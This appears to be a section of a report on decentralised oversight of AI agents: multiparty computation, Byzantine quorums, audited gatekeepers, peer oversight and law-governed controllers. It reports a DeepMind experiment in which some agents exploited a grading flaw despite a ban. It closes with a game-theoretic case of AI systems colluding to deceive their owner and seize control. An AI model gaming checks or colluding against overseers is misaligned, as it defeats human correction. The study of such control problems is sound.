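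These replies are only partly convincing, because someone has to decide what a short rule means. The earlier proposal concedes that "keeping the peace" does not settle how a watchman should respond to Chinese military action against Taiwan. It suggests a court-like panel for unclear cases, but that panel would then hold much of the watchman's power. Forethought also recognises that if the rules are too hard to amend, a mistake may last forever, and if they are too easy to amend, hostile groups may rewrite them.

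Correlated failure is the other main objection. If all the watchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought suggests building them to different designs that enforce the same rules, but notes that more designs mean a higher chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, every colony has the same 1% chance of being unprotected, and they would all be unprotected together. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance that some colonies are unprotected rises to 9.6%, but probably only a tenth of them would be. Using ten designs is better if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, but much worse if one unprotected colony can destroy all the others.

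Extensive surveillance would also reduce privacy and self-government. Forethought replies that the watchman should act only against the gravest harms and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. The watchman could also switch itself off once the universe had expanded so much that no galaxy could affect another, although it would then no longer prevent suffering within a galaxy.

In a comment on the earlier proposal, one reader asked, "But who night-watches the night-watchman?" The proposal's main answer is to divide the job among three systems, so that one would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the watchman's powers, and a third would act. The United States and China could also each build a watchman to oversee the other, but the proposal leaves open how the two would settle a disagreement.

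Forethought relies on verification instead. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined powers. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the watchman would enforce only its few rules. This is Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify, applied to a system that would have to be more capable than everyone it watches. No current method could give such a guarantee for a large language model.

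## Replacing the monitor with a protocol or a quorum

Agents that don't want to depend on a single monitor can follow a protocol to work out the monitor's answer among themselves, or give the job to several monitors and accept only decisions that a quorum supports. A protocol removes the monitor, but only for questions that somebody can write down as a calculation. A quorum can rule on anything a single monitor can, but the agents still have to trust most of its members.

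### The God Protocols

In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) starts from the best third party imaginable. All parties send their inputs to God, who reliably works out the results and returns them. God is perfectly discreet, so no party learns more about the others' inputs than it could infer from its own input and the output. This God is not omniscient, because it receives only what the parties choose to send.

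In cryptography, secure multiparty computation protocols produce the same outputs without the third party. Each of n parties holds a private input xᵢ, and together they compute an agreed function f(x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose the buying, scheduling and finance agents plan to spend 20, 35 and 10 units next week. They want to check the total against their budget without revealing their figures to one another. Each agent splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure after any whole thousands are dropped. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

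| Figure | Share held by buying | Share held by scheduling | Share held by finance | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying: 20 | 417 | 880 | 723 | 2,020 |
| Scheduling: 35 | 152 | 391 | 492 | 1,035 |
| Finance: 10 | 608 | 275 | 127 | 1,010 |
| Subtotal without thousands | 177 | 546 | 342 | 1,065 |

Each agent adds up the shares it holds and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals come to 1,065, so the total is 65.

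The scheduling agent has received only the number 880 from the buying agent. The two missing shares could complete any figure from 0 to 999, so the scheduling agent learns nothing about the buying agent's figure from 880. From the total, it can infer that the other two agents plan to spend 30 between them, but not how they divide it. If it and the finance agent shared their figures, they could work out the buying agent's 20, but they could also do this with God's answer.

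Other calculations work similarly, because programmers can build them all from additions and multiplications. Additions need no messages until the end, but multiplications require the agents to exchange new shares. Szabo warned that the method could be as slow as one arithmetic operation per network message. Later protocols are much faster, but running a large language model this way still takes far longer than running it normally.

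Szabo's own example is a negotiation. In the earlier case, the buying agent would pay up to 50 units and the supplier's agent would accept as little as 35. With a protocol, the two agents can learn that a deal is possible and split the difference at 42.5 without showing anyone their limits. The buying agent can work out the supplier's limit from the result, because 42.5 is halfway between 35 and 50, but only after the price is settled.

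### How many dishonest parties a protocol can tolerate

The simple addition protocol works only if everyone follows it. The finance agent could wait to hear the subtotals 177 and 546, then announce 442 instead of 342. The others would calculate a total of 165, and only the finance agent would know the correct total, 65.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses a scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir that can correct such lies if there are enough agents. To share the figure 20 among four agents, someone picks a random straight line that has height 20 at x = 0, such as 20 + 7x. Each agent gets one of the line's heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 27, 34, 41 and 48. Any two heights determine the line, and therefore the secret. In the real scheme, which drops multiples of a prime number much as the example above dropped thousands, a single height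 reveals nothing about the secret.

Suppose the third agent reports 50 instead of 41. The other three points lie on one line, while no line through the false point passes through more than one of the true ones. The agents can therefore discard the 50 and recover the 20. With only three agents, one of them lying, each pair of points gives a different line, so the agents can tell that somebody has lied but not who.

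This is why a protocol without cryptography needs more than three times as many parties as liars. Other assumptions lead to other thresholds. Cryptographers established the main ones in the late 1980s, and the 2006 paper and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) review them. In the table, n is the number of parties and t is the number of dishonest ones. All four rows assume that messages arrive within a known time.

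| What the dishonest parties may do | What the protocol assumes | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules but pool what they see | Private channels between parties | n > 2t |
| Anything | Private channels | n > 3t |
| Anything | Private channels, a way to broadcast the same message to all, and a small chance of error | n > 2t |
| Anything | Cryptography that the parties can't break, and a small chance of error | n > t |

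The threshold for parties that only pool what they see comes from multiplication. To hide a secret from t parties, the shares must lie on a curve of degree t (a straight line has degree 1). Multiplying two such curves gives a curve of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine.

Cryptographic protocols can keep an honest party's input private even if everyone else cheats. Szabo notes, though, that such protocols may let a single participant halt the calculation. A firm might accept this for a weekly budget check, since it can exclude that participant and start again, but not for a safety check that has to finish on time.

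### When agents can replace a mediator

These thresholds come from models in which each party is either honest or dishonest. Game theorists instead assume that every party pursues its own interests and breaks the rules whenever doing so benefits it. They ask when agents can do without a mediator, a trusted party that collects their messages and privately advises each one what to do.

Suppose two suppliers' agents both want to use a loading bay in the morning, but both lose a day if they both arrive then. A mediator could toss a coin and tell the winner to come in the morning and the other to come in the afternoon. Neither agent can do better by ignoring the advice if the other follows it, which makes following it a Nash equilibrium. The agents can replace the mediator if they can reach the same result through "cheap talk", meaning free, non-binding messages.

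A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no agent can gain by deviating alone. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, give an example in which everyone plays 0 and earns 1. An agent that switches to 1 alone gains nothing, but if exactly two switch, they earn 2 each and the rest get nothing, so a coalition of two can gain by deviating.

In the other example, each agent earns 2 if all of them stay to bargain. If any agent leaves, those that leave earn 1 and those that stay earn nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single agent that leaves for no good reason reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

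The 2006 paper addresses both dangers with a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, in which no member of a coalition of up to k agents can gain by deviating, and up to t further agents can do whatever they like without making the others worse off. Those t agents may be faulty, malicious or have unexpected aims. If a mediator can achieve such an equilibrium, the agents can reproduce it themselves under any of the following conditions.

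| Conditions | Agents needed | Smallest group for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cryptography, punishment or knowledge of preferences | n > 3(k + t) | 10 |
| Known preferences and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Known preferences and cryptography | n > 2(k + t) | 7 |
| Known preferences, a punishment and cryptography | n > k + 2t | 5 |

A punishment is a way of acting that leaves deviators worse off than if they had cooperated, such as refusing to trade with them. The results hold when agents talk in synchronised rounds and then each make one move at the same time. With cryptography, an agent may still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

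The 2007 paper gives different thresholds for the cases with cryptography. The agents need n > k + 3t, or n > k + t if they also have a public-key infrastructure, a trusted system that records which cryptographic key belongs to whom. For k = 2 and t = 1, that means six agents, or four with the infrastructure. These later figures are the better ones for designers to use, because Abraham and colleagues prove that smaller groups can't replace every mediator, while the limits in the 2006 paper were only conjectures. A smaller group may still be able to replace a particular mediator.

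The proofs also have to deal with the finance agent's trick of learning the result and leaving the others with a false one. In each round of the 2006 solution, the agents exchange shares that contain the real result with probability α and a recognisable dummy otherwise. Nobody can tell which until all the shares are in. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

Suppose each agent values the outcome at 2 if everyone learns the result, at 0 if nobody does, and at 5 if it alone does. An agent that withholds its share gets at most 5α on average, while cooperation eventually brings it 2. An agent therefore gains nothing by withholding as long as α is at most 0.4. With α = 0.25, withholding brings at most 1.25 on average, and cooperating agents need an average of four rounds. To choose α, the designer has to know how much the agents value each outcome, which is why some rows of the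 table require known preferences.

AI agents rarely work in synchronised rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends the analysis to messages that may take any finite time. The group then needs n > 4(k + t), or n > 3(k + t) if it accepts a small error, which means 13 or 10 agents in the example. The group must be larger because its members can't distinguish a slow agent from one that refuses to answer. They also need a rule for talks that never end, such as a default action or instructions that each agent leaves in advance.

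A more basic difficulty arises if messages cost anything, as they do for agents that pay for computing. Abraham and colleagues show in the 2011 article that no useful (1, 1)-robust equilibrium then exists, however large the group. Some agent has to send the first message, and if the recipient is a faulty agent that never replies, the sender would have done better not to send it. The sender's plan is therefore not robust, because a robust plan must be best whichever agent is faulty.

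The 2011 article suggests weaker definitions, such as one in which each agent chooses the plan with the best worst case, and cites working systems built on them. Inside one firm, the problem hardly arises, because the agents have no money of their own and the firm can instruct them to send the messages. The game-theoretic results matter most for agents with different owners, who are also the least likely to agree on a monitor.

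### What no protocol supplies

A protocol can't make the agents tell the truth about their inputs. Suppose the scheduling agent enters 45 instead of 35 in the budget calculation. The protocol correctly reports a total of 75. The scheduling agent subtracts the 10 it added, and it alone learns the true total of 65. The same lie would work with a trusted mediator. Abraham and colleagues therefore promise in the 2006 paper only to reproduce what selfish agents could compute with a mediator, and this limit excludes some functions because agents could lie in this way.

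When agents may be faulty or malicious, a result counts as correct if it is right for some set of inputs that differs from the true set in at most t places. How much protection this offers depends on the function. One false input can change a total by any amount, but the median of 20, 35 and 10 stays at 20 even if the scheduling agent enters 900 instead of 35.

An omniscient monitor could compare the scheduling agent's claim with its context and catch the lie. For a protocol to do the same check, the agents' owners have to include the evidence in its input. Szabo suggests that parties commit to their transaction records beforehand, in a form they can't alter later, and audit the records inside the protocol. They would learn whether the records agree without seeing one another's transactions. But the audit only checks records, so it can't verify how many valves are actually in a warehouse.

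Protocols also can't decide questions that nobody has turned into a function. If the agents disagree about what a manager meant by "no new suppliers", they have no function to compute. Szabo acknowledges that a protocol does only what its algorithm specifies and can't replace third parties who contribute insight a computer can't provide.

That last category has shrunk since 1997, because a language model is a program and can interpret an order. In principle, the agents could run one inside a protocol and get the same ruling a monitor would give, without showing anyone their contexts. This would take a very large amount of computation, and the agents would still have to choose the model and its instructions, and its mistakes would affect their rulings.

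The protocol also doesn't enforce its result. If the agents calculate that their plans exceed the budget, a payment system still has to block the excess spending.

Abraham and colleagues concede in the 2007 paper that their results shift trust from the mediator to private channels and, in some cases, to the public-key infrastructure. That infrastructure includes certificate authorities, trusted parties that Szabo later criticised as expensive and easy to attack. The shift is still worthwhile if many groups can reuse the same infrastructure and it has no access to their inputs.

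### Why three monitors cannot tolerate one liar

When the agents need judgement as well as arithmetic, they can ask several monitors and follow a quorum. The monitors first have to agree on what each of them has said, even though some may lie and tell different monitors different things. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement. Abraham and colleagues note in the 2018 paper that a trusted mediator makes the problem trivial, because everyone can send the mediator a value and receive the majority's value back.

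Suppose monitor A rules on a payment and sends its ruling to monitors B and C. The honest monitors must end up with the same ruling, and if A is honest, that ruling must be A's. To guard against lies, B and C also tell each other what A told them.

A tells B "approve", but C tells B that A said "refuse". B has two possible explanations:

- A is honest and told both of them "approve", and C is lying. B must then approve.
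- A is lying and told B "approve" and C "refuse", and C is reporting this truthfully.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both, and it approves. But if A is the liar, C has heard "refuse" from A and "approve" from B, and by the same reasoning it must refuse. The two honest monitors therefore disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because the liar can keep behaving exactly as an honest monitor would in the other case.

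A fourth monitor, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, and each adopts the majority of the three reports it has.

| Liar | What A tells the others | Reports available to the honest monitors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | "Approve" to all | B and C each have two "approve" and D's false "refuse" | B and C approve |
| A | "Approve" to B and C, "refuse" to D | B, C and D each have two "approve" and one "refuse" | All three approve |

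If A says nothing to one monitor, that monitor can count the silence as "refuse", and the same procedure works. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group without signatures needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. With only 3f members, the group can split into three blocks of f that reproduce the dilemma of A, B and C.

Digital signatures remove the dilemma if messages arrive on time, so three monitors are enough to tolerate one liar. If A must sign its rulings, C can't forge a "refuse" from A. If A signs two contradictory rulings, B and C can show them to each other, recognise A as the liar and both default to refusing.

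### Quorums when messages may be late

Signatures are no longer enough if messages can take any length of time. A lying agent may never answer, so the group has to act without waiting for everyone.

In the original budget case, suppose the firm has paid for the parts and has 60 units left. It can afford the workers at 35 or the insurance at 30, but not both. With three monitors, the payment system must approve a payment with two signatures, because the third may never arrive. If monitor 2 breaks the rules, it can sign for the workers with monitor 1 and for the insurance with monitor 3. Both payments then go through, and the firm overspends even though monitors 1 and 3 followed the rules.

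With four monitors, the payment system can require three signatures and still approve a purchase without the liar's. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at most one of whom is lying. The honest one won't sign for both purchases, so at most one can go through. If up to f of n monitors may lie, the system can wait for only n − f answers, and any two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. At least one of these must be honest, so n − 2f must exceed f, or n > 3f. If monitors may crash but never lie, the sets need to share only one member, so 2f + 1 monitors are enough.

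The honest monitors might also split evenly between the two purchases, so neither gets three signatures. Complete protocols therefore add rounds in which the monitors settle on a single proposal.

Agreement of this kind ensures that the monitors act on the same decision, but that decision may still be wrong. A language model that misreads a rule counts as faulty even if nobody has tampered with it. If all four monitors run on that model, all four may be wrong, and the guarantee holds only when at most one is faulty. This could easily happen, since the nine judges in Kohli's tests were worth only about two independent votes.

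Using different models in a quorum makes shared mistakes less common but honest disagreement more likely. If copies of the monitor can fail only by crashing, one copy can ask the model and send its ruling to the rest. This is unsafe when a copy may be dishonest, because the one that asks could lie about the answer. A quorum is therefore best suited to decisions that every honest member would make the same way, such as whether an account has enough money for a payment.

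### A replicated and audited gatekeeper

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, May 2026) measures the overhead of such protection for AI agents. It starts from SAGA, a governance system whose central component, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents and enforces the owners' rules about which agents may contact theirs. If a contact is allowed, the Provider gives the requesting agent the other agent's details and a one-time key.

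The Provider doesn't compare the agents' beliefs or plans, so it does only a small part of an omniscient monitor's job. But every agent has to trust it. Laws and colleagues designed several ways to reduce how much the agents have to trust it.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it relies on | Requests handled, compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated | Prevents false decisions and blocked requests | At most f of 3f + 1 copies are compromised | About 1% |
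| Monitored | Detects false decisions after a short delay | A trusted verifier and reliable logs | About 95% |
| Audited | Detects false decisions with a probability that grows over time | The Provider can't recognise the audits | About 85% |

The replicated design runs both parts of the Provider, the database and the controller that makes decisions, as groups of copies that must agree on every operation. It gives the strongest protection, but the copies have to exchange many more messages.

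The hundredfold drop is only a rough estimate of how much replication reduces capacity. Laws and colleagues replicated only the database in these tests, so a fully replicated system might be even slower. They also used different database software for the replicated design than for SAGA, which may account for part of the drop.

The difference in delay for a single request was smaller. With components spread over three continents, the replicated design took about 2.5 seconds to set up a contact, while SAGA took about 0.3. The agents' language models spent between 8 and 34 seconds computing during the same tasks. A firm whose agents seldom contact new partners might hardly notice the extra delay, but the design could not handle thousands of requests per minute.

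In the monitored design, a verifier compares the requests sent to the Provider with the changes in its database. Every request must lead to the right change, every change must come from a request, and every answer must match the database at the time it was given. The verifier waits briefly for late records (100 milliseconds in the experiment) before raising an alarm. It detected every fault introduced in the experiment. But the verifier is itself a central monitor, so the owners have to trust whoever runs it.

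Auditing needs no such party. Users send the Provider test requests with known answers, much as Rahman's restaurant owner secretly takes money from the till. They might register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should reject, or revoke an agent and then try to reach it. If a dishonest Provider cheats on a share α of requests, each test exposes cheating with probability q, and the auditor makes m tests every δ seconds, the expected time to detection is

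δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

With four tests every 15 seconds and q = 1, a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests lasts about 20 seconds on average. One that cheats on 1% lasts more than six minutes, and one that cheats only one particular victim may never fail a test. The formula holds only if the Provider treats auditors like everyone else, so auditors have to imitate ordinary users' software, timing and behaviour. Capacity fell because audits made up a quarter of the traffic in the experiments.

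Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid that divides the agents among several Providers. The most sensitive agents use a replicated Provider, and most of the others use monitored ones. With one replicated Provider in ten, the average delay across all ten was about twice SAGA's, but the sensitive agents still wait as long as in the fully replicated design.

None of these designs hides the data from the Provider. Replication makes leaks more likely, because an attacker can get the data by breaking into any one of the four copies. Multiparty computation can hide the data from each individual party, but it is too slow for much of the Provider's work.

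The designs also depend on the Provider's job being simple. Every honest copy can apply a contact rule in the same way, and auditors know the correct answer to their tests. If the ruling is about how much stock a retailer should keep, honest copies may disagree and auditors don't know the correct answer.

### Tasks that need no coordinator

Some of a monitor's work can be done without a central observer or a vote. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies which tasks these are. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured it in 2010, and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved a version for database queries the following year.

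A task is monotonic if new information can add to its answer but never withdraw any part of it. In symbols, S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T), where P(S) is the answer based on the facts in S. Under the theorem, machines can carry out a task consistently without coordination if and only if the task is monotonic. For such a task, the machines still have to send each other facts, but they never have to wait for a vote or for confirmation that no more facts are coming.

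Suppose the agents in the budget case send each other numbered records of their purchases, and nobody can cancel a purchase. An agent that has received records for 40, 35 and 30 can announce that the group has spent more than 100. The overspend is a stable condition, so the agent doesn't need to check whether it has every record. The record numbers keep it from counting a purchase twice.

The statement "we are still within the budget", by contrast, requires coordination. An agent with records of purchases for 40 and 35 finds a total of 75, but a record of a third purchase, for 30, may still be on its way. The agent has received the same messages whether or not that purchase exists, so it can't safely make the statement until the other agents confirm that they have nothing to add.

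The same distinction applies to contradictions between claims. If agents only add dated claims to a shared record, a contradiction between two claims is permanent, and any agent that finds one can report it without consulting the others. But an agent needs the whole record to certify that it contains no contradictions.

Permission and arbitration usually need coordination. If a rule gives the money to the most urgent request, each new request can change the result, so somebody has to decide when to stop accepting requests. Fixed quotas, like those in Heng's experiment, handle this coordination in advance by dividing the money among the agents, but one agent may run out while another has money to spare.

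## Peer oversight: agents that check one another

Agents can also oversee one another directly if each has some power to stop the others from doing harm. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) define this formally for processes in which agents make decisions one after another. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it had a strategy that would have prevented all harm no matter what the other agents did. A process ensures peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach.

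### Six factories and three lakes

The main example has six factories on the shores of three lakes. Factories 1 and 4 can discharge waste into lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 into B or C, and factories 3 and 6 into A or C. Each factory must discharge one load, in numerical order. The fish in a lake die only if all four factories on its shores discharge there.

| Agents | Factories each agent controls | Agents responsible if fish die |
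|---|---|---|
| One | Red: all six | 1 |
| Three | Red: 1 and 4; Amber: 2 and 5; Green: 3 and 6 | 2 |
| Two | Pink: 1, 2 and 3; Purple: 4, 5 and 6 | 2 |

With one agent, Red can always save the fish by putting two loads in each lake. If it fails to, nobody else can step in.

With three agents, suppose factories 1 and 3 discharge into A and factory 2 into B. The remaining factories can add at most two loads to any lake, so only A can still reach four. That would happen only if Red sends factory 4's load there and Green sends factory 6's. Either agent can save the fish by choosing its other lake. The same reasoning applies whenever two of the first three loads go to the same lake. If they go to three different lakes, no lake can reach four.

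Either of two agents can provide the same protection. Pink can put one of its three loads in each lake, so that no lake can receive more than three in total. Purple can do the same with its loads, because Pink's factories can't put more than two in any lake. If fish die, each agent had a way to prevent it and didn't use it.

### Dividing control among k agents

Mohsen and Naumov prove the general result that if dividing the decisions among any number of agents can ensure k-oversight, then dividing them among just k agents can too. Fewer than k agents can't be enough if harm is possible at all.

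Their method finds such a division by working backwards from the harm. It assigns each point in the process the smallest number of avoidable wrong moves that lead from there to harm.

1. Harmful outcomes get 0, as does every point from which harm is inevitable.
2. A point without a number gets 1 if a single move from it can lead to a 0, or if every move from it leads to a point that already has a number.
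3. The method repeats this with 2, 3 and so on, until no more points qualify. Harm is impossible from the points that remain.

If the process starts at a point numbered k or higher, agent 1 gets the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 gets those at points numbered 2, and so on up to agent k. A move can lower the number by at most one, and every decision offers at least one move that doesn't lower it. So on any route to harm, every agent must have lowered the number when it could have avoided doing so. If the process starts below k, no division of control ensures k-oversight.

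In a smaller version with only the first three factories, two loads are enough to kill the fish. After factory 1 discharges into A, factory 2 can make harm inevitable by choosing C, because factory 3 must then add a second load to A or C. Since a single wrong move can make harm inevitable, no division of control ensures two-oversight.

With six factories, it takes three wrong moves to cause harm. One leaves two loads in the same lake, and the other two come from the remaining factories on its shores. The factories can therefore have three-oversight, one more than in the examples. One agent controls the first three factories. Two other agents split the rest so that each controls one of the two factories that could still kill the fish. Which of these two controls factory 5 depends on which lake is in danger.

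The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of points in the process, but that number can be huge. Six decisions with two options each give 64 possible sequences, and twenty give more than a million. Designers also have to list the harmful outcomes beforehand. The method is therefore better suited to a fixed approval procedure than to agents that can browse the web and write their own programs.

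### Being able to prevent harm and doing so

In the budget case, any of the three agents could have kept the total within 100 units by buying nothing. The case therefore has three-oversight, the most that three agents can provide, but the firm still overspent.

Mohsen and Naumov suggest (k + 1)-oversight as a defence against k colluding agents. It ensures that at least one agent outside the conspiracy can prevent the harm, but that agent still has to notice the danger and act.

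The agent also needs to know when to act. A strategy in this model specifies a move for each point in the process, so the model assumes that an agent always knows which point the process has reached. An agent that never buys anything doesn't need this knowledge, but it is useless to the firm. An agent that holds back only when the money is running out needs to know what the others have spent, which the agents in the budget case didn't know.

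Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a game of drawing straws to show why knowledge matters when assigning responsibility. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. One straw would give him the result he wants, but it would be odd to blame him for picking the other. They therefore consider a stricter test, in which an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome and knew how. If a firm applies this test to its agents, it can hold responsible only those with up-to-date information, so peer oversight needs something like a shared record.

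The power to stop an action also doesn't ensure that a necessary one happens. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, the US president has to authorise a missile launch, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. Each of the three can prevent a launch, so all of them are responsible if one happens. But none can ensure a launch, so nobody is responsible if a necessary launch doesn't happen. If a firm required all three agents to approve the insurance payment, any of them could stop a wrong payment, but none could ensure that the firm paid a valid bill.

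The paper proves that, when agents have full information and the decision is yes or no, every possible outcome has somebody responsible for it only in an "elected dictatorship", where every course of events includes a point at which one agent, not necessarily the same one each time, can settle the matter either way. If both paying and refusing can be serious mistakes, this is an argument for giving somebody the final say, as a central arbiter would have.

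Shared responsibility can also weaken each agent's reason to act. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as usually undesirable, because each party may wait for another to step in or blame another afterwards. They prove that in sequential decisions where everyone sees the earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship avoids it. Two-oversight deliberately creates the overlap that Naumov and Tao try to eliminate. A firm that wants the extra protection should therefore tell each agent which checks it must make, rather than expect several agents to watch for everything.

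### A research group that caught its own cheats

The Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents and 71 mathematics problems shows what can happen when agents notice wrongdoing but have no power to stop it. According to Clark, the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every proof the grading software had accepted. They were told not to cheat and that the organisers would detect it if they did.

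The agents properly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Agents then finished the rest in 27 minutes by cheating, which a flaw in the grader made possible. The researchers divided the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
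| Unaware | 62% | Didn't notice the cheating |

The rules of the experiment rewarded cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some agents also saw that nobody had punished the cheaters and concluded that the warning was a bluff.

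The whistleblowers examined the library, warned other agents, refused to continue and proposed repairs to the grader. But Clark reports that they had no way to dispute a proof, remove one from the library or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their complaints during the run.

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it, although nobody had assigned them to police the others. This is encouraging evidence that current models can check their peers. However, it was not k-oversight, even for k = 1, because the agents could not stop one another from cheating.

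The researchers didn't test a central monitor, so the experiment can't show whether one would have done better. A monitor that examined every accepted proof might have stopped the cheating within minutes. But the grader was itself a central checker, with a much narrower job, and the agents discovered that it was wrong. A monitor with the same flaw would have approved the same false proofs.

The researchers also didn't test peers with the power to intervene. If any agent could have paused a proof until somebody reviewed it, the 24 whistleblowers could have suspended the cheats' proofs, but the 14 cheats could also have suspended honest ones. A vote of all 100 agents might not have helped, because 24 votes are far short of a majority and most agents didn't know there was a problem.

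The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs. But the percentages are a poor guide to other groups, because they describe copies of one model doing one kind of task under rules that favoured cheats. The researchers recommend giving agents ways to resolve disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources.

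### A controller beside each agent

Agents can be held to rules without a central overseer or peers willing to enforce them. Minsky and Cong (2019), in *Scalable, Secure and Broad-Spectrum Enforcement of Contracts*, describe law-governed interaction, which Minsky had been developing since at least 2000. Each agent communicates only through its own controller, a small program that enforces a common set of rules, called the law. Every message passes through the sender's controller and then the receiver's, so both can check it. *Dependable Management of Untrusted Distributed Systems* (2014) presents this as a way for participants that may not know or trust each other to rely on everyone following the law.

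The law is a function:

law(e, s) = (m, s′).

Here e is an event, such as the arrival of a message, and s is what the controller has stored so far. The law determines the actions the controller must take (m) and what it must store afterwards (s′). Controllers don't need to know one another's current state, so they can all work at the same time. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (2014) cites measurements from around 2000 showing an overhead of about 50 microseconds for fairly common laws.

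One of Minsky and Cong's laws gives each agent $1,000 and lets it send others any amount up to its balance. The sender's controller subtracts the payment, and the receiver's adds it. In the budget case, the firm could give the buying agent 40 units, the scheduling agent 35 and the finance agent 25. The finance agent could pay the insurance bill of 30 only if another agent transferred 5 units to it. The group could never spend more than 100, even though no controller adds up the total.

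A law that each controller applies locally can thus have a global effect, as *Establishing Global Policies over Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2014) points out. The law works much like the fixed quotas in Heng's experiment, except that agents can pass on money they don't need. It does not determine who should give up the 5 units. To make the insurance a priority, the firm would have to add a rule that takes the money from another agent, or let the agents negotiate.

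The paper on social networks also notes that a law of this form can't contradict itself, because it gives a ruling for every combination of event and stored state, but it can still be wrong. Every controller would then enforce the same mistake. Controllers also can't observe what happens inside the agents. They can block a payment that is too large, but they can't tell whether an agent has misunderstood the reason for it.

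A faulty or compromised controller is a more serious danger, because it could let its agent send money the agent doesn't have, and the other controllers would accept the payment as genuine. Minsky and Cong call this the approach's "Achilles heel", because the original design has no general way to detect such a controller. Running several copies of every controller, as a quorum of monitors would, could solve the problem, but they think this would take too many resources for most uses.

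Their solution, Cop, adds an inspector. The software that hosts the controllers records every message they send or receive in a ledger. For each event, the inspector works out what the law required and compares this with what the controller did. If the two differ, it has the controller replaced and restores the correct stored state. Several inspectors can divide the controllers among themselves, because each controller's record can be checked separately.

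In tests of a prototype, the inspector found every faulty controller and made no false accusations. Detection took about six seconds on average and repair another two. The researchers couldn't test large groups on their hardware. The inspector acts after a fault has occurred, so a false payment may already have reached its recipient. A designated manager then has to decide how to undo the damage.

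Cop brings back a central check, since the agents' owners have to trust the host software, the ledger and the inspector. But the inspector only repeats a calculation that others can verify, so the owners need to trust it much less than they would a language model that interprets the agents' plans. Law-governed interaction can also support a more ambitious central monitor, as in another of Minsky and Cong's laws, which makes every controller send the monitor a copy of each message.

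### Whether the checkers would collude

Peer oversight fails if the agents agree to cover for one another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can prevent such collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay, restates the argument and lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
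|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plan can succeed without everyone | One defector ruins the plan |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible to others |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared |

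The essay argues that designers have practical reasons to choose arrangements that make collusion harder. For example, a firm might have several different systems propose plans and others look for faults in them. This would produce better plans, and any one of the critics might expose a deception.

Suppose each of 20 critics independently has a 10% chance of reporting a deception. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the critics are copies of one model that always make the same choice, that chance is 90%, the same as for a single critic.

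Some readers of the argument objected that a larger group may also contain more potential conspirators. Whether this matters depends on how many conspirators the plan needs. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of being willing to join, and any three can carry out the plan, the chance of finding three rises from 7% in a group of 10 to 59% in a group of 30. Adding agents therefore helps only if those that refuse to join can stop the rest.

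The main objection is that very capable systems would cooperate whenever it benefits them all, perhaps in ways their designers didn't foresee. Suppose two systems can either deceive their owner together or be switched off. If they succeed, each has a 50% chance of taking control. Each values taking control at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Colluding is then worth 0.5 to each on average, so they have a reason to do it even though they are rivals. The reason disappears if each values the other's victory at −1, because the average falls to 0, the same as being switched off. Critics doubt that anyone could give AI systems such precisely opposed goals.

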